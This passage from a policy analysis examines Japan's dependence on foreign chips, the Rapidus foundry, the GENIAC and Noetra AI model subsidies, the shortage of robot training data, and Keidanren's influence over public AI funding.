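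| Chip manufacture | Mainly Taiwan, with Korean memory | Mainly Taiwan, with Korean memory | Japan, with some foreign machines and probably Korean memory |
| Data centre | Japan or abroad | Japan | Japan |
| Cloud operation | American company | Japanese company | Japanese company |
| Electricity | Depends on the site | Japan, largely from imported fuel | Japan, largely from imported fuel |

Moving from the American cloud to the Japanese data centre removes the most sudden danger, because no foreign cloud company can close the developer's account. A foreign government would also find it harder to demand the data. The GPUs already in the building would keep working even if the US government banned further exports.

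The data centre still depends on spare parts and Nvidia's software updates, and within a few years it will need new GPUs to keep up. A long export ban would leave the developer with ageing hardware, and a war over Taiwan could stop new supplies for everyone. The effects would be gradual, giving Japan useful time to find alternatives, but it would have no Japanese-made GPUs to turn to.

Even once Rapidus can make AI chips, it would reduce Japan's dependence on foreign companies less than its supporters might hope. If Nvidia hired it to make GPUs, Japan would no longer need a Taiwanese factory for them, but Nvidia would still own the design and decide who could buy the chips, subject to American export rules. Japan would depend less on foreign companies if Rapidus made chips designed in Japan, such as the AI processors of the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, because the two most valuable steps,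 design and manufacturing, would then both be in Japan. But the designers would probably use American software, and Rapidus would still rely on IBM's technology and on extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The US government has previously used its control of such technology to restrict chips made outside the United States.

### Whether Rapidus is worth the cost

Taxpayers could lose most of what they have put in. Rapidus aims to list its shares by about the fiscal year ending March 2032, but the technical delays may push that back. One government official told Reuters that the outcome will not be clear for ten years and that "no one will be able to take responsibility". Supporters can answer that the money insures Japan against a Chinese move on Taiwan, which would make a working factory in Hokkaido worth far more than its ordinary profits. In the meantime,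 the factory would give Japan's makers of materials and equipment a customer close to home. But it would provide this insurance only if it could make the chips Japan needs in large numbers, which Rapidus has yet to show it can do.

A shortage of customers could cause Rapidus to fail even if its technology works, because an advanced factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full. An executive at one potential customer said it could not move all its orders to Rapidus because it feared TSMC would not take it back if things went wrong. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees room for Rapidus in the roughly 20% of the market that TSMC does not dominate, where buyers with small orders struggle to get capacity. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, says that one or two advanced chipmakers are "nowhere near enough" for the world. Both have a point about demand,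 but the delay has postponed the AI chips, which are in the strongest demand.

Rapidus's shareholders Toyota, Denso and Sony could order the standard chips, since they make the sort of products that use them. Keidanren asked in 2024 for closer links between making advanced chips and creating products that need them, and it could press its members to place orders. An order from Toyota would be better evidence than another subsidy that Rapidus can compete, because Toyota would be spending its own money and choosing Rapidus over TSMC.

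Critics also object that a factory that relies on foreign technology does not make Japan independent. That is correct, but Taiwan's factories also use Dutch machines and American software, and no country makes everything an advanced chip needs. Rapidus makes sense as protection against losing Taiwan's factories, but it offers much less protection against US export restrictions.

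## Japanese foundation models and the public money behind them

The phrase "Japanese foundation model" can mean three things. A general model would do whatever ChatGPT does and compete with the best American systems. A specialised model is usually smaller and built for the Japanese language or for one industry. A robot model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Japan could do well in one of these and badly in the others. Since 2023, both Keidanren's requests and the government's money have moved from text towards robots.

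### From Japanese text to factory know-how

In October 2023 Keidanren was mainly interested in text and images. It wanted business and government to build a large, high-quality Japanese-language database, because most training data contained too little Japanese. Research agencies and other public bodies would contribute their data, companies would link theirs to it, and a new framework would reduce the cost and risk of taking part. Keidanren did not say who should run the database or pay for it.

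It also wanted developers to be able to delete particular data from a model after training. This ability would reassure data contributors, but it is technically hard to achieve because training spreads what a model learns from one document across billions of numbers.

Keidanren gave robots more prominence in April 2024, when it called for the thorough introduction of AI and robots, along with shared infrastructure for computing and data. In May 2025 it made its second proposal on "industrial data spaces", which let companies exchange data under common rules. The next month it set up a public-private data-space council with the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services. Keidanren presents the council as a result of its proposal, so this is one of the few documented links between a Keidanren request and a government action.

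The Robot (AI+) proposal followed in March 2026. In its May strategy, Keidanren repeats that robots with AI should generally support people where human judgement is valuable, but could replace them entirely where workers are scarce or the job is dangerous. It wants companies of all sizes to turn their workplaces' skills and know-how into a lasting asset, and to use such robots in logistics, construction, care and disaster response as well as in factories.

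Keidanren wants the government to review rules that assume a human will do the work. The new rules would list what is forbidden and allow the rest. Keidanren also wants officials to work with companies from the first trials through technical standards and public purchasing. In the May passage on robots, it treats them as a way to raise productivity and does not ask for a Japanese foundation model.

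The shift appears to make commercial sense because an American developer can collect Japanese text from the internet but cannot collect the movements of a skilled welder in a Japanese factory unless somebody records them and agrees to share the recording. There is also demand for robots. A Reuters survey in May 2026 found that a third of Japanese companies were using or considering AI robots, led by makers of cars and other transport equipment, according to Aaj News' *One in three Japan firms using or considering AI robots* (2026).

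### How GENIAC works

GENIAC mostly supports specialised models. Companies, universities and research institutes submit plans for models, and METI and NEDO choose among the applicants. Those selected get help with the cost of computing power, usually the largest training expense, and with work on data. They also share what they learn with one another. METI chose 10 developers for the first round in 2024, 20 for the second and 24 for the third, in 2025.

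The programme also tries to find customers for the models. At an event in May 2025, 18 of the developers showed their work to about 120 people from user companies, investors and other organisations (GENIAC, 2026). METI was also running a prize for practical uses of AI in areas such as manufacturing and customer support.

GENIAC defines domestic AI broadly. One participant, ABEJA, adapts open models for each client, much as Mikitani recommends. It has used AI in factories to detect pipes corroded by salt, and reports that this cut the work involved to a quarter of what it had been. Future, an IT consulting firm, developed a model for Japanese and software, including old programs in languages such as COBOL. The model beat Meta's open Llama models on some tasks. DATAGRID, a start-up from Kyoto University, developed models for editing product images and detecting deepfakes.

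Others trained large language models from scratch. The National Institute of Informatics began training a model with 172 billion parameters with GENIAC's help. When it released a finished version in December 2024, it reported that the model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Preferred Networks' group trained PLaMo-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, and reported results in Japanese competitive with GPT-4's. These results were respectable for teams with a small fraction of OpenAI's budget, but GPT-3.5 had come out two years before the institute's model, and GPT-4 about a year and a half before PLaMo-100B.

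In 2026 the programme turned towards industrial data and robots. *METI and NEDO back AI-Ready data and robotics models under GENIAC* (2026) reports that METI and NEDO selected 11 research projects on 14 May. Nine are about converting industrial data into a form AI can use, and two are about robot foundation models.

### Whether Japanese models are better at Japanese

In its 2023 argument about language, Keidanren assumed that a model trained on more Japanese would serve Japan better. Some customers still thought so in 2025. An employee of ITOCHU Techno-Solutions, which builds IT systems for other companies, told GENIAC that foreign models still had limits in Japanese even after further training. The employee also said that relatively few of the specialised Japanese models at the event could be used immediately.

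Japanese developers did less well on broader tests. In 2025 American models held the top places in the Nejumi leaderboard, a ranking by the software company Weights & Biases that tests models in Japanese. This undermines the idea that a model will be best in Japanese because its developer is Japanese, though a general ranking may miss a Japanese model's advantage in areas such as insurance documents or regional dialect.

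A consultant from Nomura Research Institute, which advises companies on AI, asked at the GENIAC event for standard tests based on real business tasks, with comparisons against advanced foreign models. Developers would have good reason to support such tests if their specialised models are as useful as they believe.

Buyers also came to the event for reasons other than language. Benesse, an education company whose AI services run on OpenAI's models, was looking for Japanese partners because customising those models was extremely expensive. Algomatic, a start-up that sells AI agents, found that companies worried about the security of sending data to foreign models. Price and control are now probably better selling points for Japanese models than fluency. A Japanese supplier can win customers on these points when the job does not need the best model.

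### Noetra and its trillion yen

The national model project is much larger than GENIAC. According to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026), the government has promised up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years through NEDO. Of this, 387.3 billion yen is for fiscal 2026, and later payments depend on progress. The first year's money is more than five times the cloud subsidy of April 2024. The full amount would be about half of what the state has formally allocated to Rapidus.

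METI announced the aid on 30 June 2026. It described the model as the foundation of a physical AI system that controls robots, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) reports. The recipient is Noetra, whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in it, including banks, steelmakers, robot makers and AI developers such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Engineers on loan from the core members and other organisations do the research.

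In NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), the company sets out three stages:

- from fiscal 2026, a reasoning model with advanced Japanese, as the core of AI agents
- by fiscal 2028, a model that handles text, images, video and audio together
- in fiscal 2030, "Real-world Native AI", which would understand space and other physical properties.

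Noetra will start with a language model, the field in which American companies have the longest lead, although the government is funding the project mainly because of robots. This order has a technical reason, which is that a robot has to understand the spoken instructions it takes. The language model would only need to be good enough for a factory, not the best in the world, and Noetra could put the rest of its effort into data that its rivals do not have.

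The plan depends heavily on Nvidia. Noetra will begin on computers run by Japanese providers, then build its own centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. That is nearly seven times the number of Blackwell chips that SoftBank finished installing in July 2025. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) places the centre in Sakai, near Osaka. It also reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which is selling the chips, attended the launch and called the data from Japan's factories a national treasure.

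Construction should begin in April 2027 and the centre should open in June 2028. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips about once a year, so by then Rubin will no longer be its latest. Noetra will have nine or ten months after the opening to finish most of its work for the fiscal 2028 model, unless it can do much of the training elsewhere.

December 2026 is too early to judge the project by its results. Noetra plans to start building its first model in the fiscal year ending March 2027, and work on the centre is not due to start until April 2027. The next test is whether METI attaches clear standards to the payments that depend on progress. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, formerly of SoftBank, has called the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*). If officials come to agree, they will find it very hard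 to stop the payments.

### The shortage of robot data

Japan's industrial data could matter most for robot models. Language models learn from the enormous amount of text online, but nobody has stored a comparable record of how hands and machines move things. Training a robot model requires examples that link camera images and a person's instructions to the movements that follow.

*ロボット基盤モデルへの取組み* (Domae, 2026), a slide deck on robot foundation models, describes a "100,000-year data gap" between the real-world data available for robots and the language and images on the internet. Yukiyasu Domae, who wrote it, leads a research team at the national institute AIST. The deck also shows why companies might not need to close the whole gap. Domae's colleagues trained an existing robot model further on 1,100 examples, or about six hours of data, and the resulting system followed spoken or written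 instructions. Adapting a model to one set of tasks thus takes fairly little data compared with making one that can work anywhere.

The government's robot strategy of March 2026 is meant to address both problems. It calls for a Japanese multimodal model that developers could use as a base for robot models, and it lets GENIAC pay for robots that collect data. The AI Robot Association, which companies and researchers founded in 2025, is also developing a robot model. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the strategy, the association will publish a test version as open source around June 2027. Smaller companies could then adapt it without waiting for Noetra.

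Dependence on foreign suppliers is a bigger worry with robots than with chatbots. In October 2025 METI argued that multi-purpose robots will one day do part of the country's work, so Japan needs its own technology and supply for economic security. A ministry that lost its chatbot could go back to older software for a while, but a care home that had replaced half its night staff with robots would have a more serious problem if it lost them.

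Japanese companies also risk making excellent robot arms and motors while somebody else earns most of the profit, as happened to makers of personal computers that ran Microsoft's software. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Japan’s manufacturing sector and the race for physical AI* argues that more and more of the value in robotics lies in the foundation model instead of the machine.

Japanese manufacturers are using American AI technology rather than waiting for a domestic model. Fanuc, one of the world's largest industrial robot makers and an investor in Noetra, is building on Google's Gemini, according to Digital Today's *Japan manufacturers team up with Google Nvidia to step up factory robot*. Fujitsu, another investor, is working with leading robot companies on Nvidia's technology, according to IMPO's *Fujitsu, Leading Robotics Companies to Use Nvidia Tech in 'Physical AI'*. These companies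 may be sensibly protecting themselves in case the domestic model fails, but Noetra will have to win customers even among its own shareholders.

### The government as a customer

Ministries could give domestic models an early market. The Digital Agency has built Gennai, an AI service for civil servants. In October 2025 it announced that it would work with OpenAI on Gennai, and in December it invited developers of Japanese language models to offer them for a trial. Trying domestic models alongside an American one is close to the mix of suppliers that BSA and Mikitani recommend.

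A trial costs much less than building a new national model. If civil servants can choose between models when drafting answers to parliament or summarising public comments, their choices could show whether the Japanese ones are good enough, which a laboratory test cannot. Other buyers would benefit only if the agency published all the results, including the bad ones.

The government may put more public money into robots. On 12 November 2026, Takaichi met companies working on physical AI, which asked for support for Japanese robots from development to mass production and multi-year support for customers who install them. Takaichi told the growth strategy minister, Minoru Kiuchi, to reflect the requests in an action plan due by the end of the year, according to 日本時事新聞's *高市首相、フィジカルAI企業と官邸で意見交換* (2026).

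### Requests and results

The table sets Keidanren's main requests on models and data against what the government has done.

| Keidanren's request | Government action | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for AI research and computing (2023) | GENIAC; up to 1 trillion yen for Noetra | Met |
| A large Japanese-language database (2023) | GENIAC supports data work, but its May 2026 data projects are industrial | Mostly open |
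| Image and video models that earn money (2023) | GENIAC supported developers such as DATAGRID | Met on a small scale |
| Models that can spread abroad (2023) | METI was considering help for expansion in South-East Asia in 2025 | At an early stage |
| Use of workplace know-how in robots (2026) | GENIAC data and robot projects; open robot model due in 2027 | Under way |
| Government support from robot trials to purchasing (2026) | Action plan due by the end of the year | Undecided |

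The government has gone further with Noetra than Keidanren asked in 2023. Keidanren recommended spreading limited resources and did not propose a single national company or a sum close to 1 trillion yen.

Keidanren's March 2026 proposal probably did not create the robot policy, since METI had published its outline five months earlier. On 10 March, a week before the proposal, the Growth Strategy Council presented a draft investment plan that gave physical AI a prominent place, according to SEISANZAI Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026). The full robot strategy followed on 26 March, nine days after the proposal. Keidanren had been asking for more robots since 2024, so it may have helped lead to the policy, but by 2026 it and the government were mostly saying the same thing at the same time.

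### Whether Keidanren speaks for the recipients

Critics can point out that some of Keidanren's leaders run companies that benefit from the policy. Noetra's published list has 42 names. Comparing it with Keidanren's officers in June 2026 shows that 12 of the 45 chairs and vice chairs, including those of the board of councillors, come from companies or groups on the list. Among them are Keidanren's chair, Tsutsui of Nippon Life, and the heads of Sony and NEC, two of Noetra's four core members.

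The overlap is weak evidence that Keidanren obtained the money for companies close to it. The other two core members, SoftBank and Honda, have no officer at Keidanren. NTT and Toyota both have vice chairs there and do not appear on Noetra's list. Almost any project with 44 large Japanese investors would include many companies from Keidanren's leadership. Most of Noetra's investors also expect to use the model rather than sell it. Nippon Steel wants to improve its steelworks, and Kajima, a construction company, wants to improve its building sites.

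A more serious problem is that Keidanren's members have conflicting interests. Some sell AI, while others mainly buy it and would lose if public policy pushed them towards a worse product. Keidanren has so far avoided this conflict by asking for the ability to develop AI without asking anyone to buy the result. The conflict will be harder to avoid if Noetra produces a mediocre model and its backers look for guaranteed customers.

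Supporters of the project reply that a foundation model is a shared cost that no single company would bear. A manufacturer that paid for one alone would share the benefit with its competitors, its suppliers and the firms that later hired its engineers, so each company would prefer to let another go first. Public money can get the work started, and so can shared data, since one factory's records are not enough to train a general robot model.

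This is a good argument for cooperation, but not necessarily for a subsidy of this size. Divided equally among the 44 investors, 1 trillion yen is about 23 billion yen each, or less than 5 billion a year. Sony or one of the large banks could easily pay that. SoftBank's parent company has put more than $30 billion into OpenAI, about five times the whole subsidy, so a shortage of capital can't be the main reason SoftBank's project needs state money. More likely, the investors consider the project too risky or expect too many of the benefits to go to others.

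Taxpayers can reasonably pay for those wider benefits if other companies receive them. Noetra says it will release its models outside the group in stages, and 台灣產經新聞網 reports that it will open them widely to Japanese companies, subject to security rules. The price and timing of the release will matter more than the promise to make it. The subsidy supports Japanese industry if, for example, a small machine-tool maker in Nagano gets the model on the same terms as Sony. A two-year head start for Sony would mean that taxpayers had paid for part of its research.

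Keidanren wants private-sector experts involved in choosing projects, but these experts will often come from companies that are applying or have invested in an applicant. Its position would be more convincing if it asked NEDO to exclude experts with such ties from these decisions and to publish test results for every model that receives support. Both rules would benefit Keidanren members that buy AI and would be unlikely to hurt those that sell good models.
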